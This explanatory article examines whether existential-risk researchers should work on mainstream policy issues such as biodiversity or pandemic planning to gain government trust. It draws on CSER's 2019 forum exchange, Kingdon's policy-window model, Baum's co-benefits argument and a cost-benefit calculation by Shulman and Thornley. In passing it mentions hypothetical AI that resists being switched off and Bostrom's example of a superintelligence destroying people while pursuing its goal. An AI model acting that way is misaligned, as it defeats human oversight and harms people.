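# Working on mainstream policy issues as a way to gain a hearing for global catastrophic risk

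## Existential risk research and its difficulty in reaching governments

Existential risk research is the academic study of events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It draws on philosophy, computer science, biology, climate science and disaster studies. Many researchers in the field want governments to act on their findings, but governments have mostly been slow to do so. Some researchers have therefore proposed an indirect route, in which the field begins with mainstream issues that governments already work on, such as pandemic preparedness, biodiversity loss or disaster planning, and earns trust that could later help its work on more extreme risks. The direct route is to name the largest risks to policymakers from the start and ask for action on them. Which route works better depends largely on why governments have been slow.

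### Definitions and origins

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential, such as a worldwide dictatorship that never ended. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, quote one of his examples, in which people give a mathematical problem to a superintelligent machine and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very severe harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. A volcanic eruption that dimmed the sun for several years and starved a large part of the world would be one example, even if the survivors were farming normally ten years later. According to Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity's greatest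 threats*, the difference is that humanity cannot recover from an existential catastrophe.

Worry about such events is older than the field. Scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945, and the Pugwash Conferences, which Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started in 1957, kept scientists from both sides of the Cold War talking. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, credit Pugwash with groundwork for the test ban treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. So scientists with alarming news have reached governments before, but these scientists had two advantages. Several had helped build the bomb they warned about, and governments already employed generals and diplomats to deal with it.

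Bostrom's 2002 paper treated all threats to humanity's future as a single class, whatever their cause, and Beard and Torres date the field from it. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 (it has since closed). The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute followed in 2011, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012, and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. The Cambridge centre was the subject of a 2019 exchange about working on mainstream policy issues to gain a hearing for global catastrophic risk. Much of the funding came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with what they have. Many of them give great weight to people not yet born. The movement also supported policy institutes, including the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

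### What the field studies

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic count of this literature in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. Many were irrelevant because "existential risk" can also refer to a patient's illness or a threat to one industry. The team used bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar when their reference lists overlap, and gave less weight to references that many documents share. Software then grouped the connected documents into clusters. The nine authors read titles and abstracts and removed the clusters that most of them judged irrelevant, which left ten clusters and 1,105 documents for the review.

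Existential risk research grew from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, but the field is still small. About a quarter of each year's documents concern AI, and slightly fewer concern climate change. Other clusters cover pandemics, governance, biotechnology and the food supply after a catastrophe. Authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60% of the publications, and about three quarters of the authors are men. In 2020 the pandemics cluster grew while all the others shrank or stayed the same size. Jehn and colleagues suspect that researchers switched from other topics to Covid-19.

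Nuclear war oddly has no cluster of its own, ecosystem collapse gets little attention, and the team found no research on great-power war as an existential risk. These gaps are partly due to the search method. Older research communities study these hazards under their own names, so the search misses papers on nuclear winter that use neither search phrase. It probably also understates the field's interest in AI, since much of the technical work appears on web forums that OpenAlex does not index.

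Even so, existential risk researchers and diplomats were writing mostly about different dangers, and this mismatch matters for anyone hoping to advise governments. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2020 search of the United Nations digital library in which Boyd and Wilson found that 69% of the mentions of existential hazards concerned nuclear war, while other hazards hardly appeared.

### Why officials hesitate

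Some governments have paid attention to existential risk. The British government's chief scientific adviser gave it a chapter in his 2014 annual report, and the Finnish government sponsored a report on it in 2017. The research organisation RAND published an assessment in 2024 as a result of an American law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. Many countries still leave such risks out of their national risk assessments.

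Most explanations of why existential risk research struggles to reach governments come from researchers. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) draws instead on interviews with 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. They included civil servants at the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, as well as their counterparts in companies and civil society. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes and ran from late 2019 through 2020, so some took place before Covid-19 and some during it. Nathan and Hyams began with trusted contacts, then interviewed people those contacts introduced. They sorted the transcripts into four themes: scepticism about existing arrangements, realism about politics, the influence of individuals, and governance outside government. A sample this small, recruited this way, cannot show how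 common any opinion is, and Nathan and Hyams do not claim that it can.

Most of the interviewees did not dismiss the risks. They thought existing arrangements were inadequate and expected governments to improve them only after a disaster. In late 2019, one adviser predicted that the world would take pandemic preparedness seriously once something had happened, much as the United States had rethought its security after 11 September 2001. So disbelief is probably not the main obstacle, at least among specialists.

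Probability is a more serious difficulty. There are no past human extinctions from which to work out a rate, and expert guesses vary enormously. Suppose the yearly chance of an event that kills all eight billion people is one in 10,000. That comes to 800,000 expected deaths a year, enough to justify a large programme. If the chance is one in ten million, the figure is 800. An adviser who cannot say which is nearer the truth gives a finance ministry little basis for a decision. Many risk assessments place hazards on a grid of likelihood and impact, but Jehn and colleagues note that such grids can hide the difference in size between an ordinary disaster and a global one. The box for the worst impacts may hold both a flood that kills a thousand people and a pandemic that kills a billion.

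Price (2023), a philosopher and former academic director of the Cambridge centre, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that uncertainty is a poor excuse for ignoring a risk. The worse a possible failure would be, he says, the more improbable it has to be before anyone may ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost with its crew of seven in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while engineers put it at about one in 100 launches, and the launch went ahead over the objections of engineers who had foreseen the fault. Price concedes that his rule would forbid almost anything if the imagined disaster were big enough. He replies that we should rely on experts, and adds that the probabilities they claim for AI are far from tiny. That seems right, but officials still have to decide which experts to believe, and Price himself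 grants that there are major figures on both sides.

Most agencies deal with particular hazards. A health ministry plans for influenza and an energy ministry for blackouts, but no agency is responsible for catastrophic risk as a whole. Nathan and Hyams conclude that such risk is often overlooked almost by accident. Price wrote in 2023 that everyone knew who had to decide whether the space shuttle Challenger flew, but that no institution had that responsibility for existential risk from AI.

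Short electoral terms make this worse, because politicians who fund prevention seldom get credit for the catastrophes they prevent. Nathan and Hyams list elections among the deeper pressures towards short-term thinking, but their evidence on this is second-hand, since none of their interviewees was an elected politician. The interviewees spoke more about money and time. A senior epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because governments regard emergencies as unpredictable and exceptional. A former government researcher compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. Lack of time is a more hopeful diagnosis than the electoral calendar, because an overworked legislator might still find an hour for a good briefing.

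Existential risk research partly deserves its association with science fiction. Mary Shelley described a plague that kills everyone but one man in *The Last Man* (1826), and the science fiction novelist Isaac Asimov wrote the first book-length survey of possible existential catastrophes. Many of the field's early scholars were also transhumanists, who hope that people will use technology to overcome their biological limits. Some of them measured the loss from extinction by the number of future lives it would prevent, with estimates as high as a one followed by 46 zeros. Beard and Torres think most people who encounter the field in this form will find it absurd.

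One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders, and suggested using "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another hoped that within a few years it would be possible to mention the subject to a general without looking like a "doomsday prepper". By 2023, as Price notes, the White House and Downing Street were discussing existential risk from AI. The embarrassment had therefore eased for that risk, but not disappeared, since the journal *Nature* called such talk fearmongering that year.

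Nathan and Hyams attribute some failures to oversight, caused by crowded agendas and unfamiliar language. In these cases, they think the vocabulary officials already use, such as risk assessment and foresight, will persuade better than talk of global catastrophe. Other failures come from military rivalry, economic competition and elections. Changing those would probably take pressure from voters, and naming the catastrophe plainly may help create that pressure. This is more the researchers' inference than a finding from their interviews, but it suggests that the indirect and direct routes may suit different obstacles.

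### Policy windows and the Overton window

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon proposed a model of how governments come to act on a subject, based on three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should fix, often because figures worsen or a disaster strikes. In the proposal stream, specialists develop measures, debate them, and discard those that would cost too much or fail. The political stream consists of elections, changes of minister and shifts in the public mood. A policy window is a short period when a problem, a workable proposal and political will coincide.

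In a hypothetical river town, an engineer draws up plans for a flood wall, but the council shelves them because the wall is expensive and few residents remember the last flood. Then the river floods four hundred cellars. The next month, voters elect councillors who promised to act, the engineer resubmits her plans, and the council funds the wall before winter. Without a finished plan, the council would have bought sandbags, and if she had waited three years, voters would have been worrying about schools again. Kingdon called people like her policy entrepreneurs because they join the problem, policy and political streams while the chance lasts.

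Existential risk fits this model badly in one respect. Disasters do much to make governments notice a problem, but an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it. Researchers must either win attention without a disaster or use the windows that smaller disasters open, which can keep attention on the current disaster rather than on worse ones. Early in the Covid-19 crisis, Nathan and Hyams asked an interviewee who worked on British research policy about threats from future technology, and the interviewee soon turned to lessons from the current response.

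The Overton window, named after Joseph Overton of a Michigan think tank, is the range of ideas that politicians can take seriously at a given time without losing standing. A policy window, despite the similar name, concerns timing. The flood wall was always within the Overton window but had to wait for a policy window. A plan to demolish the riverside district and move everyone uphill might remain outside the Overton window even in the week of the flood. The interviewee who feared looking like a doomsday prepper faced the limits of the Overton window, while the epidemiologist complained that a respectable subject could not hold attention between emergencies.

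### Two kinds of legitimacy

A field can be respectable without being a proper source of advice. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash et al., 2003) distinguishes three qualities that help scientific advice influence decisions. Salience is relevance to the decision at hand, credibility is the soundness of the evidence and argument, and legitimacy is the perception that the people who produced the advice were unbiased and treated differing values and interests fairly. Existential risk research can fall short on any of these. A paper about machines in 2100 has little salience for an official whose budget is due in March, and a probability based on one author's hunch has little credibility. Advice from a field whose authors are mostly men, and mostly in Britain and America, may lack legitimacy with a government elsewhere if it seems to reflect other people's priorities, even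 when the science is sound.

Arguments about the indirect route use "legitimacy" in two senses. A field has perceived legitimacy when officials and other experts accept it as a proper source of advice. Its influence has democratic legitimacy when openness, accountability and public consent justify it, whether or not officials accept the field. Cash and colleagues use the term in a sense closer to perceived legitimacy, because it depends on what the people involved believe about the process, but they also require fairness to opposing interests, which is partly a democratic standard.

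Policymakers can accept advice from someone who has little democratic legitimacy. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress that part of the subject deserved more attention, then helped the aide change a few words in a directive. The change steered a significant sum towards ethics research. According to the interviewee, the member neither cared about the issues nor understood them. The aide had clearly accepted the interviewee as a source of advice, but it is much less clear that any voter had a say. A campaign group that publishes everything it does and answers to its members might have a stronger democratic claim, yet never get a meeting with the aide.

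## The case for starting with issues governments already accept

In spring 2019, a co-director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge explained to sceptical readers of a web forum why the centre counted a government review of biodiversity among its highlights. His reply contains most of the case for starting with issues governments already accept. It was a comment he cut short because of other deadlines, so it rests more on his experience than on evidence. CSER's later guide to policy work is more useful for learning what its researchers did.

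### The 2019 exchange

That March, the British Chancellor of the Exchequer announced a global review of the link between biodiversity and economic growth, led by the economist Partha Dasgupta, an emeritus professor at Cambridge who chaired CSER's management board. CSER gave three reasons to care about biodiversity in *Prof. Dasgupta to lead UK Govt Review of the Economics of Biodiversity* (17 March 2019). The loss of a species is irreversible. Pollinators alone bring the British economy an estimated £680 million a year. And a sudden change in the ecosystems that supply food and water could be catastrophic for human societies, although CSER acknowledged that the likelihood was uncertain. It did not mention any hope that the review would win a hearing for other risks.

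The next month, CSER (2019) used the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, to post a public version of its report to the management board. The April date comes from the next report in the series, CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report* (2019). In the posted version, Dasgupta's review came first in the list of policy work, above advice to a United Nations panel on digital cooperation and an event in Parliament about pandemics. One reader asked what biodiversity and economic growth had to do with existential risk, and added, "It is not immediately obvious to me."

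Haydn Belfield of CSER replied that biodiversity loss contributed to existential risk and that the review might influence British and international policy. A reader named John, who thought the risk was negligible, asked how it contributed and how much. Belfield said he meant that it might make other risks worse or help overwhelm a society already under strain. John answered that every political and economic problem does that, and that he had seen no evidence that biodiversity loss was among the most important. He also saw Dasgupta's influence as a drawback because it might distract officials from the real dangers.

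John had a point about contributing factors. If any source of strain qualifies, a centre for existential risk could justify a project on inefficient taxes, one of his own examples. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the co-director, did not argue very hard that biodiversity loss was an existential risk. He tended to doubt that it was one by itself, though he thought its interaction with other pressures deserved study. He defended the review mainly by arguing that it would help the field in other ways.

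A separate argument concerned a study of business school rankings in the same report. Another reader said that for the study to reduce existential risk, climate change would have to be a fairly large risk factor, greener business a good way to address it, greener teaching a good way to get greener business, and the rankings a way to change the teaching. The reader readily accepted only the last step. If the four steps were independent and each had an even chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be one in sixteen. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that the study was mostly finished before its author joined the centre's payroll, and that CSER had put its name to it partly for the contacts and reputation it might bring.

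### The defence

In the discussion under the CSER report, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that attention to one risk need not come at another's expense. He wrote that policymakers had a great deal of room to care more about catastrophic risks, and that helping them with work they had already planned would not use up that room. This fits the Dasgupta case well, because if the government was going to review biodiversity anyway, its choice of chairman took very little attention from other risks. The argument is weaker when researchers persuade a ministry to take up something new, because its staff then have to find the time. Nathan and Hyams's interviewees complained of shortages of time and money.

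His central claim was that trust earned on one issue would carry over to advice on another (credibility transfer). Existential risk had been, in his words, "a flaky-seeming topic not so long ago", and in some circles it still was. A respected scholar with links to CSER who did good work for the government would show that people in the field were useful and trustworthy on risks officials already recognised. That would improve the field's reputation and help move existential risk into the Overton window.

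Suppose a veterinary epidemiologist helps an official at an agriculture ministry write its bird flu plan. She meets her deadlines and admits what she does not know, and the plan works reasonably well when an outbreak comes. Two years later, she asks the same official to consider a pathogen engineered to spread among people. Because of their earlier work, he will take her call and has reason to think she is careful. He may still decide that engineered pathogens belong to another department, or trust her judgment on poultry but not on other subjects.

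Dasgupta's appointment is an awkward example of this. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the government had chosen Dasgupta for his earlier work on the economics of biodiversity, and by then Dasgupta had enough standing to organise workshops with the Vatican. His appointment shows that a government will trust an eminent economist on his own subject. For existential risk researchers to benefit, officials would have to extend their regard for Dasgupta to a centre whose board he chaired, and then to that centre's advice on much stranger risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh gave no instance of this happening.

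His claim that researchers learn from such work is stronger. They see how governments handle major risks, and they gain skills and contacts that they may use later on other risks. Much of this benefit remains even if no official is impressed. A researcher who has sat through the drafting of a national plan knows which department holds the budget and who can block a proposal. This knowledge may be less useful in other institutions. Someone who understands how the British Treasury runs a review could still be lost at a United Nations negotiation.

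Ó hÉigeartaigh also argued that the field did not yet know everything it would want governments to do. Researchers had not yet identified some risks. They understood others but had no solution, or had a rough solution but did not know how to get it adopted. In the meantime, they could build expertise, networks and a reputation, and help governments set up better systems for detecting and responding to new risks. He expected that reducing existential risk would depend on a few big opportunities that many smaller efforts would make possible.

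Kingdon's model supports part of this, since a researcher who starts looking for the right official after a policy window opens will probably be too late. But contacts would not have got the river town its flood wall without the engineer's finished plan. Ó hÉigeartaigh seems to have recognized this, since he wanted the field to keep working on answers while it built its position.

His last claim was that work on accepted issues can make officials willing to consider a wider range of risks, and his example was biology. Governments already had policies on laboratory safety and on biosecurity, which guards against the deliberate or accidental spread of disease. He thought the productive approach was to extend those policies to more risks, and that people who were clearly competent in the existing field would find this easier. An accidental leak of a known virus and the release of a modified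 one are fairly similar risks, and much the same officials would deal with both. A review of pollinators and fisheries seems less likely to make a minister more receptive to worries about AI.

### Limits that the defence sets for itself

Ó hÉigeartaigh did not want anyone to exaggerate accepted risks to make them look existential. He wrote that he would have been concerned if Dasgupta had pushed the government, without evidence, to treat biodiversity loss as a direct existential risk. At most, he expected the review to raise some possible worst cases and refer them to centres like his for further research. His own argument requires this restraint, because it relies on officials trusting the field for its reliable work on ordinary risks, and an inflated claim about biodiversity would damage that trust.

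He also kept the commitment small. CSER had no official position on whether biodiversity loss could cause an existential catastrophe. Biodiversity took up a small part of its resources, and the leading work came from a professor its grants did not pay. He did not think 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, should recommend biodiversity loss as a top priority on the evidence of the time.

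He also thought the field needed "purists", people who would concentrate on the largest risks. He expected that the field would eventually have to press a government to put a particular existential risk first, but in 2019 he judged that the time had not yet come for AI. He did not say how to tell when it had. Without some test, a researcher could put off pressing the government for an entire career, because each delay would seem prudent.

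CSER did some of its indirect work for reasons other than gaining influence. In the argument over business schools, Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out that some funders restrict how their money can be spent, and that academics have to keep up a reputation in their home disciplines. These constraints make it hard to judge the strategy from a list of projects, as the reader who had raised the business schools replied, because outsiders cannot tell which projects the centre chose for their effect on existential risk.

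### What CSER did in practice

The CSER guide *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk* (Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, July 2021) describes six pieces of policy work and draws advice from them. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in Global Risk* (Rios Rojas, Richards and colleagues, 2024) describes the same six cases and adds some of the outcomes.

In four cases, the researchers helped with something an official body was already doing. When the House of Lords called for evidence on AI, they wrote a short paper and answered its follow-up questions. An outside organisation trained them and introduced them to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. They then gave it expert advice, following a script in the meetings so they wouldn't leave anything out. For the Biological Weapons Convention, they asked a specialist what the negotiations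 could realistically achieve, held a workshop under rules that kept speakers anonymous, and submitted a report in versions for different audiences.

The World Health Organization case comes closest to fitting the trust argument. CSER's researchers reviewed foresight methods, which are organised ways of looking for future problems, and used workshops and interviews to design a system with the organisation. They then coached its staff through the first use and co-wrote two publications with them. One dealt with technologies that could do harm as well as good, so work on an ordinary planning tool did lead to a subject close to CSER's own. Rios Rojas and colleagues advise readers to start small, because good work "can snowball into larger engagements". They do not describe the larger engagements that followed in this case, or show that any concerned more extreme risks.

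The two remaining cases look more like the direct route. Cambridge students, with advice from CSER, published a paper proposing a parliamentary group for future generations and recruited enough members of Parliament to set it up. The group then worked with CSER and others on a Welfare of Future Generations Bill, which Lord Bird introduced. According to Rios Rojas and colleagues, it passed the House of Lords but ran out of time in the Commons. Both projects were open about their purpose. So not all six cases support the indirect route, and these two suggest that some politicians would listen to arguments about the distant future if asked.

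Much of the guide's advice concerns framing. Researchers should avoid jargon, make clear when a number is an estimate, and present proposals in a way officials will find palatable. In meetings with politicians and their advisers, they should explain why a measure will not lose votes and what it will do for the politician's legacy. In the 2024 version, Rios Rojas and colleagues add that a message should fit the official's aims and view of the problem. They say that changing that view is possible but "a very tall order".

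This casts some doubt on the claim that work on accepted issues can widen what officials consider. An adviser who always fits her message to the ministry's view of the problem may become popular there without changing that view. Both ideas can be true if officials widen their view in small steps within an existing subject, as Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed for biosecurity. They are harder to reconcile if the aim is to persuade a ministry that human extinction is its responsibility.

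The guide also recommends that researchers who ask for more resources for one thing suggest where the government could spend less, which is hard to reconcile with his claim about attention. The 2024 version adds that suggesting a cut makes the request more credible. Perhaps attention can grow while budgets stay fixed, since a minister can read about two risks in one afternoon but can't spend the same million pounds on both. If so, the indirect route would have few drawbacks while researchers wanted only a hearing, but the issues would start to compete once they asked for money.

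The evidence behind the guide is thin, and most of it comes from inside CSER. Rios Rojas and colleagues surveyed nine CSER experts, interviewed six for an hour or more each, and held a two-hour focus group with 26. They also held half-hour interviews with a policymaker and a science-policy broker, whose job is to connect researchers with officials, both of whom they describe as affiliated to CSER. The script for these two interviews included the question that matters most here, "What made you trust this academic?", but the guide does not give an answer to it. The survey asked CSER experts whether the people they had advised came back with a new project, but the guide does not report how many did.

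The guide is a sensible aid for colleagues, but it has obvious gaps as evidence for a strategy. It describes six engagements chosen because they were considered successful and gives no comparable account of any that failed. It concedes that officials sometimes never use the advice and that researchers often struggle to trace their influence. Its checklist rightly asks readers what would have happened without their involvement, but the guide does not answer that question for the six cases. It also recommends adding a column for the final outcome to the spreadsheet in which CSER recorded its policy work, so the centre had apparently not been tracking outcomes consistently.

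The centre's other accounts of its influence have similar problems. In its submission to the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of British university research, it said that its research and lobbying had led governments around the world to pay more attention to existential risk. Universities have good reason to present their influence as strongly as they can in these submissions. CSER's 2019 report noted that the *Financial Times* announced a complete review of its business school rankings four days after the study of them came out. The study may have prompted the review, but the newspaper may also have been planning it for months.

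By 2021, CSER had not settled how widely to spread its efforts. Rios Rojas and colleagues offer two strategies without choosing between them. The centre could take on fewer advisory jobs and concentrate on understanding how policy works, or it could join as many processes as possible to gain experience and avoid depending on any one of them.

### A condition for choosing the indirect route

Ó hÉigeartaigh and his critics disagreed about several quantities at once, and a simple condition helps to separate them. The condition is this reference's own. Nobody in the exchange used it, and nobody has measured its terms. The indirect route is worth taking when

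b + pqV − d > v

Here b is the value of the mainstream work in its own right, including what the researchers learn from it. The work has a chance p of giving them access to people who could act on extreme risks. If it does, q is the chance that officials' trust carries over to advice on those risks, and V is the value of the access if that happens. Displacement, d, is the loss of attention or money for other risks. The value of spending the same effort on the direct route is v, after allowing for the chance that officials ignore it. The values b, V, d and v must be in the same unit, such as the amount of catastrophic risk that a year's work removes.

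The veterinary epidemiologist could spend a year on the bird flu plan or on a campaign about engineered pathogens. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the plan is worth 2 in itself and has a 0.5 chance of giving her access to the right officials. If she gains access, there is a 0.4 chance that their trust carries over to engineered pathogens, which would make the access worth 40. Displacement subtracts 1. The indirect route is then worth 2 + (0.5 × 0.4 × 40) − 1 = 9, so if the campaign is worth 6, the bird flu plan is the better choice.

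Suppose instead that officials are less willing to hear her on other subjects, and q is 0.1. The middle term falls from 8 to 2, the total falls to 3, and the campaign is the better choice. With the other numbers unchanged, the two routes are equal when q is 0.25. Few people could say from experience whether q is above or below that, and two sensible researchers might disagree about the whole strategy because one had met more accommodating officials.

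In these terms, John put b close to zero for biodiversity and thought d was substantial. Belfield's claim about contributing factors was an argument for a higher b. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that d was small and that p and q were large enough to matter, and he saw a role for purists when v is high. CSER's guide offers some evidence for p, since CSER researchers did get into the Cabinet Office and the World Health Organization, but almost none for q. V depends on whether the field has something worth asking for by the time officials are ready to listen.

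The chance q probably also depends on how closely related the two subjects are. An official who trusts someone on bird flu has some reason to trust her on engineered pathogens, but much less reason to trust her on AI. This favours mainstream work close to the extreme risk a researcher has in mind. Biodiversity was far from most of the risks that worried CSER's critics.

The condition leaves out whether it is honest to help a ministry with one problem in the hope of raising another. It also treats the choice as all or nothing, although a centre with thirty researchers can put a few on each route and move them as it learns. And some mainstream work is worth doing even without credibility transfer. If the bird flu plan were worth 8 in itself, it would beat the campaign by 7 to 6 even if officials took the epidemiologist's advice only on poultry.

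## The case for measures that bring ordinary benefits

Some mainstream measures, such as a better bird flu plan, directly reduce catastrophic risk. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute uses such measures to argue, in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (2015), that people can reduce most catastrophic risk for reasons they already have, even if they don't care about distant generations.

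Unlike the indirect route, this doesn't require officials to trust anyone on a second subject afterwards. Baum's case depends on the term b in the condition b + pqV − d > v.

### Near-term benefits, co-benefits and mainstreaming

Baum defines the far future as anything beyond the next several thousand years. He agrees that its importance is a sound reason to prevent catastrophes, but he doubts that it motivates many people. In one study he cites, people discounted lives saved 20 years ahead at 25% a year, and lives saved 100 years ahead at 8% a year. At those rates, saving one person today is worth as much as saving about 87 people in 20 years, or 2,200 people in 100 years. Baum admits that no study he cites tested the far future argument itself.

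Baum proposes two other ways to motivate people. One is to point out that the catastrophe could happen soon, so preventing it could benefit people alive today. He went through eight categories of risk and found very few dangers that threaten only the far future, such as the slow warming of the Sun, which will make the Earth uninhabitable in a few billion years. He credits an earlier version of this argument to the American judge Richard Posner, who argued in a 2004 book that some measures against extinction are worth their cost even if we value only the present generation and the next.

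Baum concedes that this may not be enough when a catastrophe is likely to be decades away, because people often care little even about the next few decades. His other proposal therefore relies on benefits unrelated to catastrophe. He takes the idea of co-benefits from climate policy, where researchers study how a town can cut its emissions while improving its residents' health or income. He takes the idea of mainstreaming from disaster management. A coastal town may never pay for a separate hurricane programme, but planners who are already redesigning the waterfront can site new houses out of reach of a storm surge at little extra cost.

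### Easy and costly measures

For pandemics, Baum's easy measure is better public health. Governments already run systems that respond to outbreaks of every size, and improving them would help against a bad flu season as well as a plague. He therefore thinks the dispute over how severe a pandemic could become mostly doesn't matter. His costly measure is aggressive quarantine, such as blockading Japan, Britain and the major islands of Indonesia at the first alert, or even permanently. He thinks perhaps only far-future benefits could justify this. But whether a measure needs that justification depends on circumstances. Australia and New Zealand closed their borders to most foreigners in March 2020 to protect people who were then alive.

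The easy measures for environmental change include efficient buildings and vehicles, less commuting and less meat. Baum cites a 2007 study by the consultancy McKinsey, which found many ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions that would save money for whoever adopted them. He adds that people rate their commute among the least happy parts of the day. The costly measures include a high carbon tax and rebuilding the world's industry without fossil fuels. Even the easy measures may be hard to get people to adopt, since many who would save money by insulating their homes have not done it.

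He suggests regulating several emerging technologies at once, so that ordinary worries about one help create rules that also cover more dangerous ones. He also says that an AI designed to be friendly to humanity could help with other social problems, which would make it attractive even to people who do not fear AI. By contrast, relinquishment, which means not developing a technology, would sacrifice the cures or conveniences it might have brought.

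Emerging technologies are the weakest of these three cases. A better clinic is useful in almost any outbreak, but a general rule on product safety may do nothing about an AI system that resists being switched off. Baum says almost everyone would welcome a friendly AI if somebody could build one with enough confidence, but meeting that condition is most of the difficulty. He also lists these technologies as only a near-future danger. If the danger is as great as some researchers believe, people now alive might have selfish reasons to accept even relinquishing the technologies.

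### How much of the risk the easy measures cover

Baum concludes that "probably a large majority" of the total risk can be reduced without appealing to the far future. This could mean that most of the risk comes from hazards that easy measures would reduce at least slightly. His survey supports that reading, because he finds an easy measure in every category, although a few are unconvincing. For dangerous physics experiments, for example, the co-benefit is the money saved by not doing them, which he admits is controversial among people who value the experiments.

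The conclusion could also mean that easy measures would remove most of the total risk. The survey cannot show this because Baum does not quantify the hazards or the measures, and he leaves that calculation to future research.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, collect estimates that allow a rough check. The philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk over the next hundred years at about 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war, so AI accounts for about three quarters of the risk from the three. If easy measures removed nine tenths of the pandemic and nuclear risk and a third of the AI risk, which seems generous, they would remove about 6.1 of the 13.1 percentage points, or slightly less than half. Someone who thinks AI is much less dangerous than Ord does could still find that easy measures would remove a large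 majority of the risk. Anyone who accepts his figures would need easy measures that worked well on AI, and Baum's examples of these are limited.

### A cost-benefit calculation

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley ask whether the American government should pay for a programme against catastrophes on the same terms as safer roads. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's risk estimates of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics. For nuclear war, they use his 5% estimate for a full-scale war, since such a war could kill billions without permanently ruining humanity's prospects.

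If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them for a century is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. With a world population below nine billion, at least five people in nine would die in such a catastrophe. So the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

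Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a programme that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. Its largest new item is a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that would monitor waterways and wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens. The listed costs total $319.6 billion over ten years, but they use a figure of $400 billion to be cautious. They assume that the programme would reduce the decade's risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

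To put a price on this, they use the value of a statistical life, which economists work out from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a one in 10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Shulman and Thornley take the lowest figure. They also assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit after ten years, and they discount that benefit at 7% a year, the highest rate in the official guidance. Cutting the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, so the calculation runs:

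0.00055 × 330 million people = 181,500 expected lives saved

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The benefit is therefore about 1.6 times the cost. Americans already alive would gain around 80% of the years of life saved, a share worth about $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley think these assumptions are too cautious. With a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the Department of Transportation's main figure and a 3% discount rate, the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

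Their chapter makes a stronger case for the pandemic measures in a footnote, which is the part closest to Baum's argument. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, which suggests a risk of 1% a year. Reducing that to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, and the pandemic measures would cost slightly less. This argument doesn't require an estimate of the chance of a pandemic that kills five billion people. The risk of another Covid-19 is enough to justify the spending, and any protection against something worse comes at no extra cost.

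### Why they do not rest the policy on longtermism

Many longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's distant future goes well, argue that extinction would be an overwhelming moral loss because it would prevent an enormous number of good lives. Shulman and Thornley object that many people reject this premise, and that it would justify almost any sacrifice by people now alive for even a tiny reduction in existential risk. A government that followed this reasoning might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, or to pay scientists to abandon mildly risky research. Shulman and Thornley do not think a democratic government could adopt such a policy and keep it.

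They also argue that longtermists would lose little by accepting ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the best measures against existential risk already pass it and further measures would add less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that an outbreak of that size becomes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and reduce the overall risk to 0.5%. If an observatory then halved the second chance, it would remove only another 0.25 percentage points, compared with 0.5 by itself.

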